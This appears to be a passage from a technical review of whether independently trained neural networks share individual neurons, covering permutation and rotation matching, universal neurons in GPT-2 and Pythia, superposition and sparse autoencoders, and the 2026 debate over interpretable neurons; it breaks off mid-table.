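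The rotated score is therefore a stricter chance level than the score after shuffling inputs, because rotation removes only the agreement between the two networks' axes, while shuffling destroys everything they share. The rotated score is well above zero, partly because the best of many candidates will be somewhat similar by chance. If one of two identical layers of n uncorrelated neurons with equal variance is rotated at random, a rotated coordinate has a correlation of about √(2 ln(n) / n) with its best partner, which is about 0.36 for 64 neurons and 0.16 for 512. In real layers, neurons are correlated and most of the variation lies along fewer directions, which crowds the coordinates together and can make chance matches much closer.

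A fall in the average score doesn't measure how many neurons share an axis with the other network. The fall could come from a minority of neurons with excellent counterparts, while the rest match no better than random directions would. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU, which act along the neuron axes, might favor some axes over others. That would explain why one network's axes are not arbitrary, but the favored axes could still differ between two networks.

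### Newer image networks, layer by layer

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same idea to every convolutional layer of four architectures newer and deeper than AlexNet. For each architecture, they trained two copies on ImageNet from different random starts. They computed the average correlation of the best one-to-one matching, then rotated one copy's activations at random and matched again. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the layers of each architecture.

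| Architecture | Score with original axes | Score after rotation | Advantage of original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The last column gives the difference between the two scores within each layer as a percentage. This must be a percentage of the rotated score, because a drop from the original score could not exceed 100%. An advantage of 202% means that the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. The lowest and highest values in a row may come from different layers.

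In all four architectures, scores were highest in the early layers and declined with depth. A permutation is a fair model of the best early layers, where average correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 give it about 40% to 56% of the error from predicting each neuron's mean. It is a bad model of the worst deep layers, where averages of 0.20 to 0.29 make its error 1.4 to 1.6 times that of predicting the mean. Even there, the original axes generally did better than random ones. Rotations and general linear maps fitted better than permutations throughout. Untrained copies of the networks had lower scores than trained ones, so the architecture alone does not produce the agreement.

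The decline with depth that Kapoor and colleagues found differs somewhat from Li and colleagues' result, in which the fourth layer matched worst and the fifth a little better. One study measured an average correlation and the other a share above a threshold, and AlexNet has only five convolutional layers. Both found that early layers match best. Kapoor and colleagues took one value per channel from the center of the image, which might have distorted the comparison, but a random position gave nearly the same scores.

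The original axes had a smaller advantage when the same architectures were trained on CIFAR100. The advantage was at most 64% in any layer, and in at least one layer of ResNet50, rotation raised the score by about 3%. Two copies of ResNet50 were also trained on ImageNet without labels, using a method that teaches a network to recognize altered versions of the same picture. Rotation lowered their average score by about 15%, so the shared axes do not depend on the networks having learned the same category labels.

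Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave a different result. Kapoor and colleagues compared the vectors for the class token, an extra position in the sequence that gathers information about the whole image. Random rotation made no detectable difference to the matching score in any layer. The class token's vector belongs to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own. This explains the result better than GELU, the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers, to which Kapoor and colleagues partly attribute it. They think GELU leaves more freedom to rotate than ReLU does, but feed-forward neurons with GELU also allow only reorderings. The experiment supports the view that directions in the residual stream are largely arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether transformers share neurons.

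### Letting some neurons go unmatched

An average over a layer combines neurons that have close counterparts with neurons that have none. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, separate the two groups by matching only part of each layer. The user sets the fraction of the total weight to match, and the method finds the best pairing for that fraction. To choose the fraction, they plot the total mismatch of the best pairing against the fraction left out and look for the bend in the curve, where leaving out more neurons no longer reduces the mismatch much. They describe this as a rule of thumb, which fails when the curve has no clear bend.

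Forcing every neuron into a pair can produce misleading scores, as one simulation shows. The reference layer had 100 neurons. One candidate layer contained counterparts of all 100 plus 60 neurons of pure noise, and a second had 100 neurons, of which 80 were counterparts. When every neuron had to be matched, the second candidate scored higher, 0.42 to 0.34, even though it contained fewer counterparts. With partial matching, the first candidate scored higher, 0.72 to 0.65.

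The three researchers then applied the method to two copies of ResNet18. For a sample of channels, they generated images that activated each channel as strongly as possible. The images for the two channels in a pair were nearly identical in the best-matched tenth but showed different patterns in the worst-matched tenth. This agrees with what Li and colleagues saw in AlexNet, and it adds a check that doesn't rely on the photographs used for matching.

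They also repeated the rotation test on smaller and smaller subsets of neurons, down to the best-matched ones. Rotation lowered the score for every subset in every convolutional layer. The well-matched neurons therefore have close counterparts because the networks share those axes, not just because the two layers have similar overall geometry. It is harder to tell from this test whether the remaining neurons also share axes, since every subset includes the best-matched neurons.

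### Neurons shared between copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran the first large search for matching neurons in language models, reported in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five copies each of OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which other researchers had trained from different random starts. They recorded the feed-forward neurons' activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they then found the highest correlation with any neuron, in any layer, of each other copy.

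To judge whether these correlations were high, they built a version of the rotation test into the score for each neuron. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copies by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and found the neuron's highest correlation with the resulting mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = average over the other copies of [best r with a neuron − best r with a random mixture].

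Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

These percentages are far below the 83% of channels with a match in AlexNet's first layer, but the criterion is much stricter. A neuron whose best correlation with a random mixture is 0.2 needs an average correlation of 0.7 with its counterparts to qualify. The procedure is a semi-matching, which is more lenient than one-to-one matching in that several neurons may have the same counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice strongly affects how many neurons qualify. In five copies of the small model, late in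 training, 5.7% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

Neurons with a good counterpart in one copy usually had one in all the others. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best correlation in each copy, then took the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. This difference averaged only 0.05 overall and 0.11 for universal neurons. Counterparts also tended to lie at similar depths, even though the search covered all layers.

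The universal neurons were active less often than the others, and their weighted sums were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect if each neuron detected a single rare feature. The other neurons' weighted sums were roughly normally distributed, as sums of many unrelated influences tend to be. Many universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, one was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text.

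Nandan and colleagues followed these neurons through training. A quarter of the way through, 4.7% of neurons were already above the 0.5 threshold, and more than 80% of those above it at one checkpoint were still above it at the next. They also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They measured little effect when they did the same to all the other neurons. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and the result would need replication before one could conclude that the unmatched neurons hardly matter.

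### Shared neurons in models with up to 30 billion parameters

The GPT-2 results leave the effect of model size unclear. About 1,530 of the small model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons (4.2%) are universal. The medium model has fewer universal neurons, even though it has nearly three times as many feed-forward neurons in total. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues reported a much broader comparison, covering language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion.

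Rosetta Neurons are pairs of neurons from different networks in which each neuron is the other's nearest neighbor in correlation. Apart from ties, each neuron has only one nearest neighbor, so no neuron can belong to two pairs. The pairs therefore form a partial matching, which can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column, like a permutation matrix with some of its ones removed. Used as a predictor, this matrix copies activations for the matched neurons and makes no prediction for the rest.

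The best full matching does not always contain every pair in such a matrix. In the earlier example, where one pairing had correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other 0.6 and 0.6, the rule keeps the pair at 0.9, but the matching with the largest total correlation splits it. The rule needs no assignment algorithm, which helps with two million neurons, and it works when the two models have different numbers of neurons.

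Most of the comparisons were between different model families, such as Pythia and OPT, so the models differed in much more than their random initialization. Because language models often divide text into tokens differently, Dravid and colleagues split the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. For vision, they matched models that generate images with models that analyze them.

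In both domains, the number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the total number of neurons N,

R = c·N^a,

with exponents a between about 0.5 and 0.7. The fits were close, with R² around 0.99. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more shared neurons, but that these make up a smaller fraction of the total. With a = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. At the ends of the range, the fraction falls to about 32% (for a = 0.5) or 50% (for a = 0.7). The language models ranged from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, an exponent of 0.6 implies about ten times as many shared neurons and about a fifth of the original fraction.

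Model families differ in training data and methods as well as in size. For a cleaner test, Dravid and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed, at five sizes all trained on the same amount of text.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Neurons | Shared before training | Shared after training | Fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
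| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest and ten times as many shared ones. The fitted exponent for this growth is 0.68. The counts settled after about 50 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, but in the two largest models they peaked before that. After 2 billion tokens, the 410-million-parameter models shared 9,770 neurons, nearly twice as many as at the end. Further training can therefore reduce the number of mutual matches, at least early on.

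In Pythia-160M, 8.6% of neurons qualify under the mutual rule, compared with about 1.3% under Gurnee and colleagues' threshold. Many mutual pairs are probably too weak to pass that threshold. The difference in criteria may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues found fewer universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, while Dravid and colleagues found that the number grew with model size.

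### Testing the mutual matches against chance

The mutual rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could accept many meaningless pairs. If the correlations between two sets of N neurons were independent random numbers, each entry in the table would have a 1/(2N − 1) probability of being the largest in both its row and its column. With N² entries, about N/2 pairs would qualify, a far larger fraction than in the trained models.

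Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, which keeps every neuron's distribution of activations but breaks the link between the models. Only about 20 to 100 mutual pairs remained, and the number did not rise with model size as a power law would predict. Chance correlations between real neurons are evidently not independent. A few neurons with extreme activations may become the nearest neighbors of many others, but each of these few can belong to only one mutual pair.

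Untrained networks also had few mutual pairs, as the counts before training in the table show. Shuffling shows that the matches depend on both models processing the same text, and the untrained networks show that architecture and random weights are not enough to produce many of them. Together, the two controls are strong evidence that most of the pairs in trained models reflect something both models learned.

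The power law also held when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the rule to accept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's k most similar. This produced more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. The trend also held for the smaller set of neurons that recurred in three model families rather than two.

### Shared neurons become more selective

The neurons that match in larger models also respond to narrower ranges of things. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly a neuron's outgoing weights favor particular tokens. They compared these weights with the vector the model uses to predict each token in its vocabulary, then computed the kurtosis of the resulting similarities, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. The average kurtosis for matching neurons increased with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near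 zero.

For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. As model size increased, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose among the shared neurons and fell among the others. Both measures are indirect, as Dravid and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no agreed test of whether a neuron represents just one feature.

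One case study used a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B, one that responds to JavaScript and has a counterpart in OPT, to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages. The functions that activated it most matched the JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no omissions and no false inclusions. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart scored only 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a random selection. This pair of neurons was hand-picked, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't measure it. In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons as a group also responded more often to code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the text, and less often to general prose.

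### A model of limited capacity

To explain both the power law and the rising selectivity, Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model based on superposition, in which a network with N neurons represents more than N features. The features are ranked by how much they help to reduce the network's errors, and the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s_r, which compares its own contribution to the neuron that represents it best with the contributions of all other features to that neuron. The model assumes that training distributes isolation so as to

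maximize Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, because making a blurred signal clearer helps more than making a clear one clearer still. The limit on the total reflects the fact that each neuron has only so much variance to divide among features.

At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. The value of extra isolation for feature r is r^(−β)/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must be proportional to r^(−β). This gives

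s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for all features beyond it. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows like r₀^β. Since the total cannot exceed κN, the cutoff grows like N^(1/β).

A neuron has a recognizable counterpart in another network only if one feature dominates it, so the model counts a feature as shared if s_r exceeds a threshold. The number of such features also grows like N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.67, and the observed range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to β between about 1.4 and 2.

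Suppose β = 1.67, the cutoff is at rank 100 and the threshold is 2. The feature at rank 10 then has an isolation score of about 45, the feature at rank 50 has a score of about 2.2, and the first 51 features are above the threshold. With ten times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about rank 390, about 200 features are above the threshold, and the feature at rank 10 has a score of more than 400. There are now more shared neurons, and they are cleaner, but most of the added neurons hold mixtures of less important features.

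The exponent is weak evidence for the model because Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately. Some choice of β would fit any exponent between 0 and 1, and assuming that β exceeds 1 already guarantees that the shared fraction will shrink. The rising selectivity is better evidence because it follows from the same equations without another adjustable number, and measurements in both language and vision models agree with it. The model also assumes that both networks have the same features in the same order of importance, yet most of their neurons fail to match because each network mixes the less important features differently.

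## How one-to-one matching can miss features that both networks have

A neuron may lack a good partner because the other network never learned the feature it responds to, or because the other network learned that feature but arranged it differently across its neurons. The matching score is low in both cases. Li and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they say that the other network did not learn the worst-matched features in AlexNet, "at least not by a single neuron". Several arrangements can produce such a false mismatch. In the calculations below, neurons are standardized unless they have explicit activation values, so copying a partner again has an error of 2 − 2r and breaks even at r = 0.5.

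### Unequal numbers of neurons

Two networks may use different numbers of neurons to span the same subspace. In a hypothetical example from Li and colleagues, one network has six filters for human faces, and the other spans the same subspace with five. One-to-one matching can pair five of the six filters with close counterparts, but it has to pair the sixth with a leftover neuron, which may have nothing to do with faces.

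A smaller version shows how large the error can be. Let a, b and c be uncorrelated signals with variance 1. One network has neurons for a, b and (a + b)/√2, and the other has neurons for a, b and c. The best permutation pairs a with a and b with b, without error, and pairs (a + b)/√2 with c. The error for that last pair is 2, twice that of predicting the mean, even though (a + b)/√2 can be computed exactly from the other network's neurons for a and b.

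When the layers are equally wide, a network with fewer face neurons has more neurons for something else. In the example, those extra neurons represent c, which the other network lacks, so part of the mismatch is real. But if one network has six neurons for faces and ten for textures, and the other has five and eleven, the two may represent exactly the same things, and even the best one-to-one matching will still pair a face neuron with a texture neuron in one of the sixteen pairs.

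Letting neurons share partners solves the problem if the sixth face filter closely resembles one of the five. But in AlexNet, the fourth convolutional layer had the lowest average correlation even when partners could be shared, so near-duplicates are not the main reason that layer matched so badly.

### One feature divided among several neurons

One network may have a single neuron for cars where the other has one neuron for cars seen from the front and another for cars seen from the side. Suppose each view appears in 5% of images, no image shows both, and each neuron outputs 1 when it detects its target and 0 otherwise. The car neuron has a correlation of 0.69 with each of the specialized neurons, but it can be paired with only one of them. The other must be paired with an unrelated neuron, even though the two specialized neurons' outputs add up to exactly the car neuron's output.

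If a neuron responds to a share s of a rare feature's occurrences, its correlation with a neuron that responds to all of them is about √s. When four neurons divide the feature evenly, each therefore has a correlation of about 0.5, the break-even point. When two neurons divide it 90% to 10%, the correlations are about 0.95 and 0.32, so the neuron with the larger share still matches well, while the other looks network-specific.

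Li and colleagues found some evidence of such divisions. They predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that favored using few of them. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first convolutional layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that these layers contain both features held by single neurons and features spread over small groups. A weighted sum can also undo other rearrangements, so these averages don't show how many neurons were divided as in the car example.

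### The same subspace with different axes

A match can also fail when both networks use the same number of neurons for the same subspace. Let a and b be uncorrelated again. One network has neurons for a and b, and the other has neurons for their sum and difference, scaled to unit variance. The correlations are:

| | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b | 0.71 | −0.71 |

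The best permutation avoids the negative entry by pairing a with the difference and b with the sum. Each pair has an error of 2 − 1.41 = 0.59, and fitting a scale only reduces this to 0.50. A rotation (including reflections) predicts both neurons perfectly. The permutation's error grows as more neurons mix. If every neuron in one network is an equal mixture of 16 neurons in the other, with plus or minus signs, no correlation between paired neurons exceeds 0.25 and the error per neuron is at least 1.5.

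Real neurons can't follow this example exactly. If a and b are the raw outputs of two ReLU neurons, their difference is negative whenever b is larger than a, and no ReLU neuron can output a negative number. To represent the whole difference, the network would need a third neuron for (b − a)/√2, and the two networks would then have different numbers of neurons. A large bias could keep the difference positive instead, but then the neuron would be active on almost every input.

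Small groups of neurons in two networks can still differ by an approximate change of axes. When Li and colleagues clustered the neurons of the first convolutional layer by how well they predicted each other, they found groups in which four neurons from each network seemed to span the same four-dimensional subspace. They concluded that the networks share these subspaces but not the axes within them. This can't be true of whole layers, since random rotation lowers the matching score in most convolutional layers. The example applies most directly to the residual stream of a transformer, where no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates.

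### Features in superposition

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, gives two networks many more ways to differ. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, by Longon, Klindt and Khosla, works out what this does to the matching score. Let Z be a table with one row per input and one column for each of F features, and suppose both networks have all of these features. Each neuron adds the features up with its own weights, so

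X = ZG, Y = ZH,

where each column of the mixing matrices G and H lists the weights of one neuron. Assume that the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that ZᵀZ is the identity matrix, and that every neuron's activations have mean 0 and length 1. The table of correlations between the two networks' neurons is then

XᵀY = GᵀZᵀZH = GᵀH.

The correlation between two neurons is the inner product of their mixing weights, so the best permutation's score depends only on how each network mixes its features, not on the features themselves. The average correlation is 1 only if G and H have the same columns, possibly in a different order. Longon and colleagues also allow sign flips in this condition, but a flipped neuron would have a correlation of −1 with its counterpart and lower the score.

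Suppose a neuron in one network represents a single feature, and its closest counterpart in the other network mixes k features equally. If the mixed neuron's column has length 1, each of its k nonzero weights is 1/√k, which is also the correlation between the two neurons.

| Features mixed by the other neuron | Correlation | Error when copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
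| 3 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.37 |

Matches can be just as poor when both networks mix features to the same degree. Suppose three neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while three neurons in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. A neuron in one network shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other, so no correlation between them exceeds 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

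This last mismatch is partly real, though. If features 1 and 2 affect only one neuron, and affect it equally, no later layer can distinguish them. For both networks to have the same features, each feature has to produce a distinctive pattern across several neurons. For example, three features could share two neurons by producing the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (0.71, 0.71) might mean that the third feature is fully active or that the first two are both partly active, but there is no ambiguity if only one feature is ever active at a time.

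The theory of compressed sensing generalizes this example. If at most K of the F features are active at once, and the mixing matrix roughly preserves distances between such sparse combinations, one can recover every feature exactly. Random mixing requires on the order of K ln(F/K) neurons, which is about 46 when 10 of 1,000 features are active. The features recovered from both networks would match one-to-one, with an average correlation of 1, even if the neurons matched badly.

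The derivation assumes that networks add features together linearly. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this assumption. It describes a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. If direction stood for a feature and length for its intensity, changing the length should not have changed the task. The experiments tested how a model responds to an added vector, so they don't rule out linear mixing in the layers that researchers have matched.

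### Why superposition is harder to undo than a rotation

A suitable weighted sum would undo each of the earlier rearrangements, but it may not undo superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied several more flexible comparisons in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, including a standard similarity score called linear CKA. This score ignores rotations because it compares how similarly each network represents different inputs. They proved that, for many inputs with uncorrelated features, it also depends only on the mixing weights.

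If two n-neuron networks mix the same F features independently and at random, the expected score is roughly n/(n + F). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it is about 0.09, even though both networks have the same features. Linear regression does little better, because each network keeps only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, and a random choice of 100 dimensions captures about 10% of the other network's variance.

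The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features compressed them more heavily. The size of the effect depends on assuming that the two networks mix features independently, which is the worst case. Real networks are trained on data in which the same features occur together, and this may lead them to mix features in similar ways. The rotation tests on convolutional networks also show that separately trained networks share some axes.

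### Testing the superposition explanation

Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces different arrangements by using toy models in which the true features are known. They trained each model to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active in 10% of the examples, and the training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. They trained two models of each size from different random starts.

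The weights of such a model show how each neuron mixes the features. For features that both models represented well, the researchers compared the mixing weights of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. For almost all neurons, the closest match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. The two models had learned many of the same features but mixed them differently across their neurons, as the theory requires.

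The researchers then tried to recover the features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which may be active for any input. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the latents. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each model, with 64 latents to match the 64 features. They compared the latents' soft-matching score with the neurons' score on held-out examples.

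With 16 and 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons. With 32, where both models represented nearly all the features, the score for the latents approached 1. With 8 neurons, the latents matched worse. The researchers suspect that the two smallest models had too few features in common, in which case the poor match would at least partly reflect a real difference between the models.

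A longer and sparser list of coordinates might raise the score by itself. To control for this, the researchers replaced one of the two trained autoencoders with a randomly initialized one of the same design. This control does not test the effect of training the autoencoders. Two trained autoencoders might agree partly because both pick out the same strong patterns in the data, whether or not the networks use those patterns as features.

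The same method gave mixed results on real image classifiers. The researchers trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and tested two layers of each.

| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | latents matched worse than neurons | latents matched better |
| ViT-B/16 | latents matched better | latents matched better, by a larger margin |

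Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer of ResNet50 has simpler features with little superposition, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors outweighed its benefits. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and had no independent measure of superposition in that layer.

In the vision transformer, the sparse autoencoder could have improved the match by finding better axes, even if there were no more features than coordinates. The recorded coordinates were the output of a feed-forward block, which goes into the residual stream, and not the neurons inside the block. The rotation test on the class token suggests that the axes of this output may be largely arbitrary. The deep layer of ResNet50 is better evidence for superposition, although it is only one layer.

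The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe how real networks arrange their features, and that an autoencoder may construct new representations instead of recovering those already in the network. Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features from the same data, which would make two networks look less alike than they are.

Liu and colleagues later compared two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most layers, one model's autoencoder latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders on both models together and rewarded them for reconstructing each model's activations from the other's latents, so some improvement was to be expected even without superposition.

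### Different layers and different widths

Most matching studies compare each layer only with the same layer of the other network, as Li and colleagues did. If one network computes a feature in its third layer and the other computes it in its fourth, the feature will look like two network-specific features. Suppose two networks learn the same 100 features, one neuron each, and independently place half of them in one layer and half in the next. Every neuron has a perfect copy in the other network, but only about half of the neurons in each layer will have that copy in the corresponding layer.

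One-to-one matching can miss a shared feature more easily in networks with a residual stream, where later layers can read the output of all earlier ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) moved the outputs of language-model neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. So a neuron could probably do much the same job a few layers earlier or later. However, counterparts in GPT-2 tended to lie at similar depths, so searching a few neighboring layers may be enough to find them.

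No permutation matrix can match two layers of different widths. If one layer has 100 neurons and the other has 200, any one-to-one rule leaves at least half of the wider layer unmatched. The extra neurons need not represent anything new. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes image classifiers he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, which divides into many neurons for specific cars in a larger network. By the √s rule, if the larger network divides the feature evenly among ten neurons, each has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the general car neuron.

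### The case against superposition

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. He helped find an early example in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. He now says the network was not storing the car feature there, because no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. He blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its architecture. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

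His essay also covers language models, where a neuron may be active in a positive or a negative direction. He counts each direction as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually extend their range during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

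In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do.

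The dispute is not settled. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write that there is ample evidence for superposition. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a direct reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sorted tokens among their blocks.

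### What clean neurons would mean for matching

Two networks can detect the same objects but categorize them differently, even if every neuron responds to one clear category. Suppose cars are rare, half are red and half blue, and half of each color appear from the front and half from the side. One network has a neuron for red cars and another for blue cars. The other has a neuron for cars seen from the front and another for cars seen from the side. All four neurons are easy to interpret, but every correlation between the networks is just under 0.5, so the matching score doesn't show that both networks detect cars. The low score does partly reflect a real difference, since no weighted sum of one network's two neurons can reproduce either neuron in the other.

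Cammarata's 90% is also a share of poles, while a permutation matches whole neurons. Let p, q and s be three uncorrelated signals of equal strength. If one neuron computes p − q and another computes p − s, each pole has one job and the two positive poles have the same job, but the correlation between the neurons is only 0.5.

A neuron's effect on the output can be simpler than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Another model might use a separate neuron for each context. All three neurons would have the same effect on the output, but matching by activation would treat the feature as divided between two neurons in the second model.

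Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are extreme, which suggests another way correlation can understate agreement. Suppose two neurons both output 10 on the same 1% of inputs, and otherwise output small, unrelated values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They agree on the inputs where they most influence later layers, but their correlation is only 0.5, because the small values contribute as much variance as the large ones. For such neurons, it may be better to compare only the strong activations.

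Conversely, neurons can match even when each one mixes many features, because they correlate perfectly if both networks mix the same features in the same way. Longon and colleagues suggest this may be one reason networks share axes.

Evidence that neurons keep their roles when a model is fine-tuned does not apply to separately trained networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the neuron in the same position in the original, which makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights. Two networks trained from different random initializations have no such correspondence between positions.

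The 2026 findings make superposition a less likely explanation for most failed matches in language models. Only 5.3% of neurons in the 410-million-parameter Pythia models had a mutual match in a copy trained from another random start. If most of the remaining neurons had one main function, mixtures of unrelated features could not explain why so many lacked a match. Features that are divided, in different layers or present in only one network would have to account for much of the gap. But the audits used newer and mostly much larger models than Pythia, and smaller models may mix features more. Auditing the unmatched neurons in two copies of the same model would show whether most of them mix unrelated features or have one main function that differs between the copies.

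## Looser mappings between networks and what they cost

Some of the false mismatches just described disappear if each neuron is predicted from a combination of several neurons in the other network. Researchers therefore also fit broader classes of transformations than permutations. A broader class can reveal agreement that one-to-one matching misses, but some of the agreement it finds may come from the extra freedom in the fit.

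### From permutations to all linear maps

Most of these mappings predict one activation matrix Y from another, X, as XT, where T is a permutation matrix, a rotation or any matrix. An unrestricted T, or general linear map, can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest. Each class contains the one before it, so widening the class can never raise the lowest error on the data used for fitting.

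Finding the best rotation is known in statistics as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A rotation doesn't change the total squared length of X, so minimizing the squared error again means maximizing the summed inner products of predicted and actual columns. Let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, where U and V are rotations and Σ has nonnegative entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best rotation is UVᵀ, and the largest possible sum is the total of Σ's diagonal entries. In the earlier example with the sum and difference of two signals, both diagonal entries are 1, so the average correlation rises from 0.71 with the best permutation to 1.

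The next table compares the three classes for a layer of 96 neurons, the width of AlexNet's first layer. The last column gives the average correlation that the best mapping between two unrelated layers would reach if fitted and scored on the same 1,000 inputs.

| Mapping class | Freedom for 96 neurons | Correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | about 498 bits | 0.10 |
| Rotations | 4,560 adjustable numbers | 0.26 |
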